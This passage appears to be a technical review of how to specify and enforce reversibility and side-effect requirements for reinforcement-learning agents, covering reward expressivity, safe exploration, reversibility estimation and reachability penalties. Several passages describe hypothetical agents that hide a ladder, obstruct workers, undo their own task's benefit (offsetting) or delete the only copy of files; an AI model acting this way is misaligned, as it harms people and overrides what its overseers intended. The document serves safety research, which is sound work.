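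In that result, the task itself stays the same from one environment to the next, but the set of policies acceptable under the instruction about home changes with the environment. Skalse and Abate prove in an appendix that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when there is a list of allowed actions for each state and the set consists of all policies that keep to the list. Their proof uses a reward of 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. This reward doesn't depend on the transition function, so it works in every environment as long as the list stays the same. For the instruction about home, the list has to change, because jumping is allowed in world 2 but not in world 1.

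### Ranking policies or picking the best ones

"Expressing a task" could mean ranking all policies correctly, or only making the right policies optimal. Skalse and Abate use the ranking because an agent in a complex environment usually won't find an optimal policy, so what it learns depends on how the reward compares imperfect ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* makes a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, an agent that stays at the start and one that walks into the fire count equally as failures, though the person who set the task would much prefer the first.

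The choice matters when a requirement is either met or not met. Under the ability reading in world 1, if we ignore the reward for being in the pit, a policy meets the requirement when it has no chance of ever entering the pit after starting from home. A reward of −1 for each step in the pit gives these policies a value of 0 and every other policy a negative value, so the optimal policies are exactly the ones that meet the requirement. The same method works in any single environment where at least one policy meets the requirement, if the reward is −1 for every action that could take the agent to a state with no way home.

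The ranking is another matter. A strict yes-or-no requirement puts all violators on the same level, below all the policies that comply. Consider agents in world 1 that walk to the field and then jump with probability ε at each step. They violate the requirement whenever ε is above 0, since they are sure to end up in the pit sooner or later. With −1 for each step in the pit, the policy's value from home is

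−8.1ε / (0.1 + 0.9ε),

which is −8.1 for an agent that jumps at once, about −0.74 for ε = 0.01 and about −0.008 for ε = 0.0001. As ε shrinks to 0, the value approaches that of staying in the field. This happens with every Markov reward, because a small enough change in the policy changes its expected return by as little as one likes. If all the violators had the same value, the field policy would have that value too, and then it would not rank above them.

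Ruling out policies that choose at random wouldn't always solve the problem. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with its own inescapable pit. Jumping into the first pit lowers a policy's value by x, jumping into the second lowers it by y, and a policy that jumps in both rooms loses x + y. The three kinds of violating policy tie only if x, y and x + y are equal, which means all three are 0 and complying is no better than jumping.

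A designer probably doesn't lose much here. She would normally prefer a robot that falls into a pit once in 10,000 steps to one that jumps in at the first chance, and during training she needs a higher reward for the first robot. If she wants all policies that violate the constraint to tie, the LTL objective G(not pit) does this in world 1, where it gives 1 to every policy that complies and 0 to every policy that doesn't. But in the two-room example it gives 0.5 to a policy that jumps in one room and 0 to a policy that jumps in both, so LTL doesn't always produce a tie.

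The two-worlds argument is more serious because it doesn't depend on the full ranking. Under the modal reward, the pit policy is optimal in world 2 and the field policy is not, and in world 1 this is reversed. An ordinary reward gives each policy the same value in both worlds, so it must rank the two policies the same way in both. For the same reason, an ordinary reward can't express the bare yes-or-no requirement in both worlds. Every policy meets the requirement in world 2, so all would have to be optimal there, and the two in the table would have equal value. In world 1 the field policy would have to be better than the pit policy.

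The fixed-policy reading is even harder to express, because a Markov reward can fail to capture it even in a single world. In world 2, an agent that sometimes climbs and sometimes stays in the pit meets the requirement, but an agent that always stays does not. If a policy that mixes two actions in a state is optimal for a Markov reward, each action must be optimal in that state, so always staying is optimal too. Skalse and Abate use this fact in the same appendix to show that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

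A weaker condition is that every optimal policy should keep a way home open. A single reward, +1 for each step at home and 0 elsewhere, meets this condition in every environment where the agent can stay at home. An agent that starts at home and maximizes this reward never leaves, so it always has a way home but does no work. No single reward, however, permits the jump in exactly those environments where the agent could come back.

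### Comparing formalisms one environment at a time

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, LTL, reward machines, long-run average reward and combinations of several rewards. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it determines whether the first formalism can express everything the second can. In many cases, neither of two formalisms can express everything the other can. For example, LTL can express some policy rankings that Markov rewards can't, because the score LTL gives a policy can jump when the policy changes slightly. But since an LTL formula is only true or false of a trajectory, LTL can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment.

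Modal rewards are not among the 17 formalisms, but if they were, they would be as expressive as ordinary Markov rewards, and no more so. Subramani and colleagues count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can produce there. The designer may choose a different objective for each environment. By the first half of Theorem 3, any ranking that a modal reward gives in one environment is one that some ordinary reward also gives in that environment. Every ordinary reward is also a modal reward that ignores τ.

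This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because the quantifiers are in a different order:

- Subramani and colleagues: for every environment, there is a reward that gives the right ranking.
- Skalse and Abate: there is a reward that gives the right ranking in every environment.

With the second order, none of the 17 formalisms can express the instruction about home. The most expressive, a direct ranking of policies, can express any objective in a given environment. But worlds 1 and 2 have the same states and actions, and therefore the same policies, so a ranking that the designer fixes in advance ranks the field policy and the pit policy the same way in both worlds.

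Comparing methods one environment at a time helps someone choosing a method for a known system, but is less useful to someone who has to write an instruction before knowing where the agent will operate.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also works mainly with single environments, and it shows that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward even there. In its simplest example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. There are two ways to do this, and any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states. To see how common such tasks are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly every case some of the sets had no suitable reward. Modal rewards never fail in this way within one environment, because each becomes an ordinary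 reward once τ is known.

### Goals stated before the environment

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) share Skalse and Abate's view that a goal should be defined before the environment. They object to defining a goal as a set of good policies because the agent would then have little left to work out. Instead, they treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, or between probability distributions over histories. They note that such goals "make no reference to the environment" and that the environment only limits which histories can occur.

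They then prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These four guarantee a utility u for each history, so the change in u at each step can serve as a reward, but that reward may need memory of earlier steps. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. It requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount, so the discount may vary from step to step.

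The instruction about home doesn't violate any of these axioms, because they apply to preferences between histories and the instruction isn't one. A preference between histories has to rank the same two histories the same way in every world, such as staying in the field and walking, jumping and then staying in the pit. The instruction permits the history that ends in the pit in world 2 but forbids it in world 1.

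Bowling and colleagues also consider the goals of a designer who has her own stream of observations. If she inspects the pit before the agent sets out and sees no ladder, that observation becomes part of her history, and her preferences can take it into account. Like putting the ladder into the agent's state, this depends on someone observing the relevant fact.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) relaxes the axioms in another way, by dropping continuity. It characterizes preferences that need two or more rewards in strict order of priority, where a lower one only breaks ties. Strict priorities would help with one weakness of the modal reward above. If each step in the pit gave a reward of 11 instead of 1, it would outweigh the penalty of 10, and the agent would jump even in world 1. If keeping a way home were the first priority, no reward for being in the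 pit could outweigh it. But if both rewards are fixed in advance and depend only on what happens, each gives the pit policy the same total in both worlds, so strict priorities don't help with the missing ladder.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to expressions in a language. The numbers are the syntax, and their meaning is the preference over behavior that they produce, so two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. By this standard, −9 per step in the pit and +1 per step in the pit have different meanings within either world. Yet both correctly translate the same instruction, the first in world 1 and the second in world 2. The instruction has a single meaning only if the meaning of a goal is a function that assigns a ranking of policies to each environment.

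## Enforcing the requirement in planning and learning

A designer who knows the transition function can search backward from home to find every state from which the agent can return, then forbid any action that could take the agent out of that set. The requirement that the agent always be able to return home becomes an ordinary safety rule, "never leave this set of states". The agent can maximize any reward within that rule, so the designer doesn't need a special reward to keep home reachable.

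This rules out only the jump in world 1 and nothing in world 2, so the agent earns its full 8.1 in world 2.

If each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can stay at home, one search is enough. From every other state in the region, some action takes the agent one step closer to home, so the rule always allows at least one action.

### When actions have chance outcomes

An action may have one possible outcome inside the region and another outside it. Suppose world 1 has two more places, an island and a cliff. The agent can row from the field to the island, but the current is too strong for it to row back.

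| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| home | stay | home |
| home | walk | field |
| field | stay | field |
| field | go back | home |
| field | jump | pit |
| field | row | island |
| island | stay | island |
| island | drift | home or cliff |
| cliff | stay | cliff |
| cliff | descend | home or pit |
| pit | stay or climb | pit |

The following algorithm finds the states in which the agent can always return without risking the loss of that ability:

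1. Start with the states from which some path leads home.
2. Keep only the actions whose every possible outcome lies in the current set of states.
3. Search backward from home again, using only these actions. Drop every state that no longer has a path home, and any home state with no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set of states stops changing.

| Pass | Actions removed | States that remain |
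|---|---|---|
| start | none | home, field, island, cliff |
| 1 | jump, descend | home, field, island |
| 2 | drift | home, field |
| 3 | row | home, field |

The first pass keeps the island because drifting may take the agent straight home, and the cliff is still in the set when the pass begins. That pass removes the cliff, so in the second pass drifting has an outcome outside the set and is ruled out. No other action leads off the island, so the second pass removes the island too.

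An agent that uses only the remaining actions can never leave the final set, and it always has a path home that stays inside. If someone recalls it, it can follow a shortest such path, replanning whenever a random transition takes it off that path. It then reaches home with probability 1, by the same argument as for finite Markov chains. With n states, the algorithm needs at most n + 1 passes, since every pass but the last removes at least one state.

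The algorithm uses only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so it can be stricter than a designer wants. If drifting leads home half the time and descending works nine times in ten, the agent's best chance of getting home from the island is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. A designer who would accept that chance has to compute probabilities. If she requires only that some path home exist, she can replace the search in step 3 with a check that each state still has an action. The agent may then visit the cliff, but it must never try to descend.

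### Exploring with a way back

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to judge whether an action is irreversible before taking it. Most exploration algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so every mistake can be undone. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

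Their own method gives the agent a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition functions. The agent may follow only δ-safe policies, which give it at least a probability δ of getting home when recalled. They show that no list of forbidden states or actions can express this requirement, because the number of visits also matters. If a crossing strands the agent one time in ten, a policy that crosses once may be acceptable at δ = 0.9, but a policy that keeps crossing is sure to strand it eventually.

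Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof uses 3SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether a list of clauses can all be true together, where each clause needs at least one of three statements to be true. They turn each clause into a gate with three passages, which are open or shut depending on which statements are true, and the agent doesn't know which ones are. Some possible world then has an open route through all the gates exactly when all the clauses can be true together. The problem is hard because the uncertainty links distant places, since one statement may control passages at many gates. In a known world, a few backward searches would show whether a δ-safe policy exists.

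The practical algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It averages the possible worlds into one model and subtracts a correction wherever the agent is uncertain about an outcome. It uses this model to compute a return policy with lower bounds on its chance of success, then finds the best exploration policy that satisfies the requirement under those bounds. At the door that may be welded shut, the correction is 0.5 per try, which lowers the estimated chance of getting through to 0, although the real chance is 1/2. The agent may therefore reject acceptable trips, but it doesn't accept trips that violate the requirement if its belief is sound.

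Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured how much it learned about the terrain by the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

| Required chance of return | Fall in entropy |
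|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped exploration, but the rover learned almost five times as much with the requirement set at 0.70 as at 0.98. Guaranteed return was impossible on this terrain. Planning took 4.6 to 10.9 seconds per step with the requirement and 1.6 seconds without it.

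In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause reduce the computation by separating danger from movement. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It starts from a small set of safe states and adds a new one only if it meets three conditions:

- Measurements taken nearby show with high confidence that the state is safe.
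- The agent can get there in one step from the states it has already certified.
- The agent can get back to those states by a route on which every state is safe with the same confidence.

The third condition is a backward search restricted to states that the measurements support. The set grows as the agent takes more measurements. Turchetta and his coauthors prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that safety varies smoothly from place to place, so that measurements in one place are informative about places nearby, which would not hold at a sudden crevasse.

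On a simulated patch of Mars measuring 120 by 70 meters, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without entering the crater. The test used narrower safety margins than the SafeMDP theorem requires, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this result. Later work applies similar methods to more realistic dynamics. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) deals with systems whose dynamics are random and unknown, and cites a method for guaranteed safe exploration of nonlinear systems.

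### Learning how to undo

A robot with cameras and many joints has far too many states for a program to search. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), the agent instead learns how to return to its starting conditions. It trains a reset policy for this together with a forward policy for the task. Before taking an action proposed by the forward policy, the agent checks the reset policy's value estimate for that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the action and switches to the reset policy, which is called an "early abort".

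If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the probability that the learned reset policy will succeed. Early aborts therefore enforce the competence condition, not just the existence of a route. An agent in world 2 that hasn't yet learned to climb would stay out of the pit even though there is a ladder. As the reset policy improves, the agent can go farther.

When the reset policy fails, a person has to restore the environment by hand, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the time needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck eventually did as well as one trained in the standard way, with half as many hard resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a higher reward,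 probably because it spent less training time at the bottom of the cliff.

These savings depend on value estimates for states the agent has hardly visited, where a single neural network can be badly wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, usually of 20 networks. With only one network, the arm failed to learn its task and still needed many hard resets. They also acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. This was acceptable in their experiments, which all took place in simulation.

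*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to identify irreversible actions without learning to reverse them. It defines the degree of reversibility φ(s, a) as the highest probability, under any policy, of ever returning to state s after taking action a there, and estimates it from the order of events. In an example from *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021), a glass that falls from a table and shatters is always on the table before it is on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either position may come first in a random pair of observations.

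A neural network is shown two observations from a run in shuffled order and learns to predict which came first. If it is very confident about the order, the method treats the transition as irreversible. Let φ̄_π(s, a) be the probability that s comes after the state that action a leads to, in runs of the policy π that contain both. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ φ_π(s, a)/2,

where φ_π(s, a) is the probability that π itself returns to s. A very low estimate therefore shows that this policy rarely undoes the action.

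A low estimate doesn't show that no policy could undo the action. If an agent in world 2 always jumps and then stays in the pit, it never returns to the field, so its runs make the jump look irreversible even though there is a ladder. The estimate follows the fixed-policy reading, while the designer usually wants the ability reading. To connect the two, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the policy takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state. Then, if some policy is certain to undo an action within K steps, the estimate is at least ρᴷ/2. For ρ = 0.1 and K = 17 this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound is informative only about actions that the agent can undo quickly. In practice, they rely on agents that keep changing their policies and act partly at random.

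The estimate can supply a penalty for irreversible actions or a filter that rejects them. In a test that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the network learned from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average. With a suitable threshold, its filter let an agent choosing actions at random keep the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801. In another test, an agent had to cross a lawn by a stone path, and the filter kept it off the grass throughout its training. But the filter had learned from earlier runs in which a random agent trampled the grass.

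Reversibility can be the wrong requirement, as in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions are irreversible, and that some reversible ones are hard to recognize, such as a push that takes 17 moves to undo. With the penalty, a learning agent solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. But by Ferret's estimate, about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for example to put a box on a target next to a wall. A filter that blocked every irreversible action would make those levels unsolvable. The requirement in Sokoban should be that the solved position stays reachable, whether or not each move can be undone.

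*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the order-of-events method for comparing only events close together in time and for applying one threshold everywhere. Its own method keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state within K steps, and adds an explicit rollback operation.

### Mistakes that experience can't correct

Agents normally learn from their mistakes, but irreversible steps prevent this. An agent in world 1 that expects a ladder in the pit discovers its error only after jumping in, when it can no longer use the knowledge. An agent in world 2 that believes there is no ladder stays out of the pit, so it never discovers its error. More training can't fix either error unless the agent gets information from another source, such as a simulator, a hard reset, another robot's accident or similar terrain nearby.

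In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Many theoretical results avoid this difficulty by evaluating an agent's performance only from its present state onward. An agent in Hell then counts as successful because all its actions there are equally bad.

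Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses his own actions, so an agent that falls into Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven scores very poorly. The agent can ask the mentor what he would do in its current state. At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has already chosen it in a sufficiently similar state. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what he says. It also asks occasionally at random, which improves the algorithm's proposals.

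The agent only has to judge whether a situation is unfamiliar, not whether a step is irreversible. This works if an action that is safe in one state is about as safe in similar states, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Under this assumption, they prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps T grows. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent inherits the mentor's mistakes, such as entering a pit in the false belief that it has a ladder.

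The amount of help needed grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. If we ignore constant factors, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and recognizing unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

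Methods that do without a mentor also rely on strong assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes earlier guarantees that don't require help but assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, observes the costs of unsafe actions and is periodically reset. If someone can rescue the agent, it may be enough for it to ask for help after it gets stuck. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a method called PAINT trains a classifier to recognize when the agent's current state is irreversible, so that a stuck robot doesn't keep struggling pointlessly until someone comes. The method doesn't help if nobody can reach the robot.

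### Undo and confirmation for agents that use tools

Language models that act through software tools can also make it impossible to return to an earlier state, for instance by deleting files, sending messages or making payments. Checking whether each action is permitted isn't enough to prevent this. In the version of Sokoban that *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses to test language models, a push is valid if the square behind the box is free. Pushing a box into a corner meets this condition but can make the level unsolvable. Similarly, an agent may have permission to delete a folder that contains the only copy of something important.

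Irreversibility also affects how many actions an agent should commit to before checking the results. *PACE* (2026), which studies when a model should stop to make a new decision, compares Sokoban with a sliding-tile puzzle. Every slide can be reversed, so a long run of wrong moves only wastes time, whereas in Sokoban it may make the level unsolvable. This suggests that a tool-using agent should run a series of searches without interruption but stop before a deletion.

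In software, a designer can often add a way back to an earlier state. If the system saves a copy of the files before each command, it adds a transition from the state after a deletion back to the state before it. The agent must not be able to delete the copy, or it could remove that transition too. Some actions have effects that no copy can undo, such as sending an email that someone has already read. Holding each message for ten minutes before sending it makes the decision to send reversible during that time.

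The agent can ask a person to confirm any command that remains irreversible. This fails if the person doesn't understand what the command will do or if the agent doesn't recognize that it should ask. A check that catches 99% of irreversible commands has a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 such commands. Asking about every command would avoid these misses, but the person would have to approve so many harmless ones that she might stop reading them. It is better to first add as many ways of undoing commands as possible, then recompute which states can be restored, and ask only about commands that could still lead out of that set of states.

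## Turning reachability into a penalty

A rule that forbids every irreversible action also forbids some that a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. If it must always be able to return to its starting state, it can't break any eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. Breaking a vase while crossing a room is also irreversible, but the agent could have walked around the vase. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this a side effect, meaning a disruption of the agent's environment that its objective doesn't require.

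Krakovna and her coauthors therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent puts states out of reach. If the penalty is the right size, it outweighs the few steps the agent would save by walking into the vase, but not the reward for the omelette. The designer first needs a numerical measure of how reachable a state is.

### Reachability as an attainable value

Let N be the number of steps that an agent following policy π takes to get from state x to state y, with N infinite if it never arrives. The discounted reachability of y from x is

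R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N].

The quantity γ^N is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks with each step the agent needs to get there, and is 0 if it never does. The discount factor γ may differ from the task's, but both are 0.9 in the running example.

Discounted reachability is an attainable value, because it is the highest expected return for the task "get to y", which pays 1 when the agent is first at y and nothing otherwise. It can be computed like any other optimal value, with R(y; y) = 1 and, for x other than y,

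R(x; y) = γ maxₐ Σ_z τ(z | x, a) R(z; y).

With γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to y. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted version approaches this probability as γ approaches 1. With a lower γ, reachability also depends on how long the agent takes to arrive. If the bridge that collapses half the time takes one step to cross, the far side has a reachability of 0.45 when γ is 0.9. The stiff door scores only about 0.47, although the agent is certain to get through eventually. With γ = 0.99, the scores are 0.50 for the bridge and 0.91 for the door.

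### Rewards that depend on what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate propose making the reward depend on the values an agent could attain. They define an affordance as an auxiliary reward function together with a discount factor. An affordance-based reward for a move from s to s′ may depend on the highest value the agent could attain for each affordance from s and from s′, provided that the reward changes continuously with those values.

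For the instruction about returning, the auxiliary task pays 1 whenever the agent enters the start state, with a discount factor very close to 1. If V(s′) is the attainable value of this task after the move, the agent receives

R(s, a, s′) × tanh(V(s′)),

where R is the base reward and tanh is a function that rises from 0 at V = 0 toward 1. Suppose the auxiliary discount factor is 0.99 and staying at home counts as entering it. In world 2, V is then about 100 everywhere, tanh(V) is practically 1, and the agent keeps its base reward. In the pit of world 1, V is 0, so the agent earns nothing there. Raising the pay in that pit to a million per step wouldn't help, because a million times zero is still zero.

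The formula removes the incentive to jump into the pit but adds no penalty for jumping. In world 1, staying in the field and jumping both earn 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the field. If base rewards are negative, the agent has a reason to prefer the pit. Suppose every step that starts outside the pit has a base reward of −0.1 because it uses energy. An agent that stays at home forever loses 1 in total. An agent that walks to the field and jumps loses 0.1 for the walk and nothing afterward, because the formula multiplies its losses by zero once it can't return.

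A designer who knows the lowest possible base reward can avoid this by adding a constant that makes every reward positive. With 1 added to each step of the original example, the agent in world 1 gets 10 for staying at home and 1 for walking and jumping. In world 2, it gets 10 for staying at home and 18.1 for the pit. This works if the run never ends, since every policy then gains the same total. If the task ends, the constant also rewards the agent for taking longer.

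The formula also penalizes risk very little. If the agent has only one attempt at climbing out of the pit, with a 1% chance of success, V is about 1 and tanh(V) is 0.76, so the agent keeps about three quarters of its reward in the pit. With an auxiliary discount factor of 0.999, it keeps almost all of it. As this factor approaches 1, the formula becomes a test of whether home is reachable at all, like EF home.

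When the instruction is to avoid any state close to an unsafe one, Skalse and Abate subtract the auxiliary value instead. The auxiliary task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. If only the first entry counts, the penalty is 1 for an unsafe state that the agent could enter on its next step, and about 0.04 for one ten steps away. Subtraction works whatever the sign of the base reward, but the designer has to decide how large the penalty should be.

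They also sketch an algorithm but did not implement it. The agent keeps one table of action values for the whole task and one for each auxiliary task. It updates the auxiliary tables with an off-policy method such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. The ability reading requires this, because an on-policy method would estimate how well the agent's current behavior gets it home. The agent computes its reward from its latest auxiliary estimates, so the reward becomes accurate as they do. It learns the main table from this reward.

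Skalse and Abate expect that one could prove convergence when the values fit in tables, if the agent explores infinitely often. They worry that it may explore too little where it would learn about the auxiliary tasks. In world 1, the agent would also have to jump, which breaks the instruction, to learn what the instruction requires.

### Measuring what is lost

The simplest penalty based on reachability compares the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state it would be in if it had done nothing. The penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase would receive no larger penalty for breaking a hundred.

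Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state x in the world and averages the losses:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. A state that has become easier to reach counts as 0, so it can't make up for one that has become harder to reach.

For the jump from the field into the pit, the baseline is the field, where the agent would be if it had stayed.

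| State x | Reachability from the field | From the pit, world 1 | Loss, world 1 | From the pit, world 2 | Loss, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| field | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| pit | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| average | | | 0.63 | | 0.06 |

World 2 has a small loss because the agent needs two steps to get from the pit back to the field. Without discounting, the penalties would be 0.67 and 0. Either way, the same formula gives different penalties for the same move, depending on whether there is a ladder. Relative reachability is therefore a modal reward, and a single rule can work in both worlds.

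An appendix to the paper gives the example of a room with two vases, which has four states depending on which vases are intact. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty relative to the untouched room is 1/2. In a second case, the baseline of doing nothing would have left only the second vase broken, but the agent has broken only the first. The agent can still reach two states, as many as from the baseline, but the penalty is 1/4 because one of the states reachable from the baseline is now unreachable. A penalty based only on the number of reachable states would be zero.

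The same arithmetic shows a weakness of relative reachability when there are many vases: each additional broken vase increases the penalty, but the increase soon becomes negligible. A room with n vases has 2ⁿ states, and breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 for the first vase and 0.999 for the first ten, so breaking another ninety adds less than 0.001.

Averaging over all states also gives home the same weight as every other state. In a world with 1,000 states, an agent that makes home unreachable but can still reach every other state gets a penalty of only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If home has all the weight, the penalty for the jump is 0.9 in world 1. In world 2 it is zero, because home is one step from both the field and the pit. This version is much closer to the instruction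 about home, but the designer has to say in advance which states matter.

### From a prohibition to a price

At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the penalty always compares an action with doing nothing at that step. The agent then pays for the jump once, since doing nothing in the pit would also leave it in the pit. From the field, the pit is worth 9 in discounted reward, so the agent jumps if

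- 9 > 0.633β in world 1, which means β is below about 14;
- 9 > 0.0633β in world 2, which means β is below about 142.

From the field, any weight between 14 and 142 keeps the agent out of the pit with no ladder and lets it into the other. (An agent that starts at home also pays a little for the walk, which changes the range to about 13 to 90.)

When the requirement is a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh it. With a weight of 20, the penalty for jumping in world 1 is 12.7, so the agent jumps if the pit gives a reward of more than about 1.4 per step. The rule from the previous section removes the jump from the agent's options, so it would keep the agent out of the pit however large the reward. If the pit in world 1 gives more than ten times as much reward per step as the one in world 2, no single weight produces the right behavior in both worlds.

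A penalty has advantages over a strict prohibition when every useful action is slightly risky, because the prohibition would keep a robot at its depot permanently. With a weight of 20, a one-in-a-million chance of getting stranded adds a penalty of at most 0.00002 per trip, so the robot can still work.

A penalty can also produce the same behavior as a prohibition. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the penalty's weight can be understood as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which maximizing reward minus penalty has the same solution as maximizing reward under a constraint. In world 1, any weight above 14 effectively bans the jump. But the designer has to know the pit's reward to calculate that number, and she added the penalty because she might not have foreseen everything that the reward encourages.

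Designers often start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does what they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can go straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm. For example, if an agent can jump into either kind of pit and the trap gives far more reward than the harmless pit, then as the weight falls, the agent goes from avoiding both pits to jumping into the trap.

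*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a later method related to relative reachability. It replaces the fixed penalty weight with one calibrated while the system runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A limit on the rate is useful when violations are small and frequent, but it is less reassuring if the first violation is irreversible.

### What to compare the current state with

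In the running example, nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline mainly affects how often the agent incurs the penalty. If the baseline is always home, the agent incurs it at every step it spends in the pit, and the critical weights from the field fall to about 1.4 in world 1 and 14 in world 2. The baseline matters much more where other people and processes also change the world. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

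The first is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person. When the person eats the sushi, every state with the dish intact becomes unreachable. An agent penalized for this loss has a reason to take the dish off the belt, although the meal has nothing to do with its task. They call this interference. Similarly, if the owner of the ladder in world 2 wanted it back, the agent would have a reason to hide it. AG EF home can create the same incentive because its target is also fixed. An agent that must keep home reachable has a reason to obstruct workers who want to close the only road there.

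The inaction baseline, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start, avoids interference. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo the good its task achieved. Suppose its task is to save a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken. Once the agent has saved it and collected the reward, the world differs from the baseline, and the agent may still be penalized for the difference at every step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

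A penalty on lost reachability applies to an intact vase because reachability is discounted. In the baseline the vase is already broken, while an agent with an intact vase needs several steps to reach a state with a broken one, so broken-vase states count as slightly less reachable for the agent. Without discounting, those states are fully reachable from both situations, and the agent has no penalty to offset.

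Offsetting can also be desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind may knock over a vase, so the agent should close it. They suggest that an agent should be free to undo what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of achieving the goal, such as the vase being safe. Telling the two apart requires a causal model of the task.

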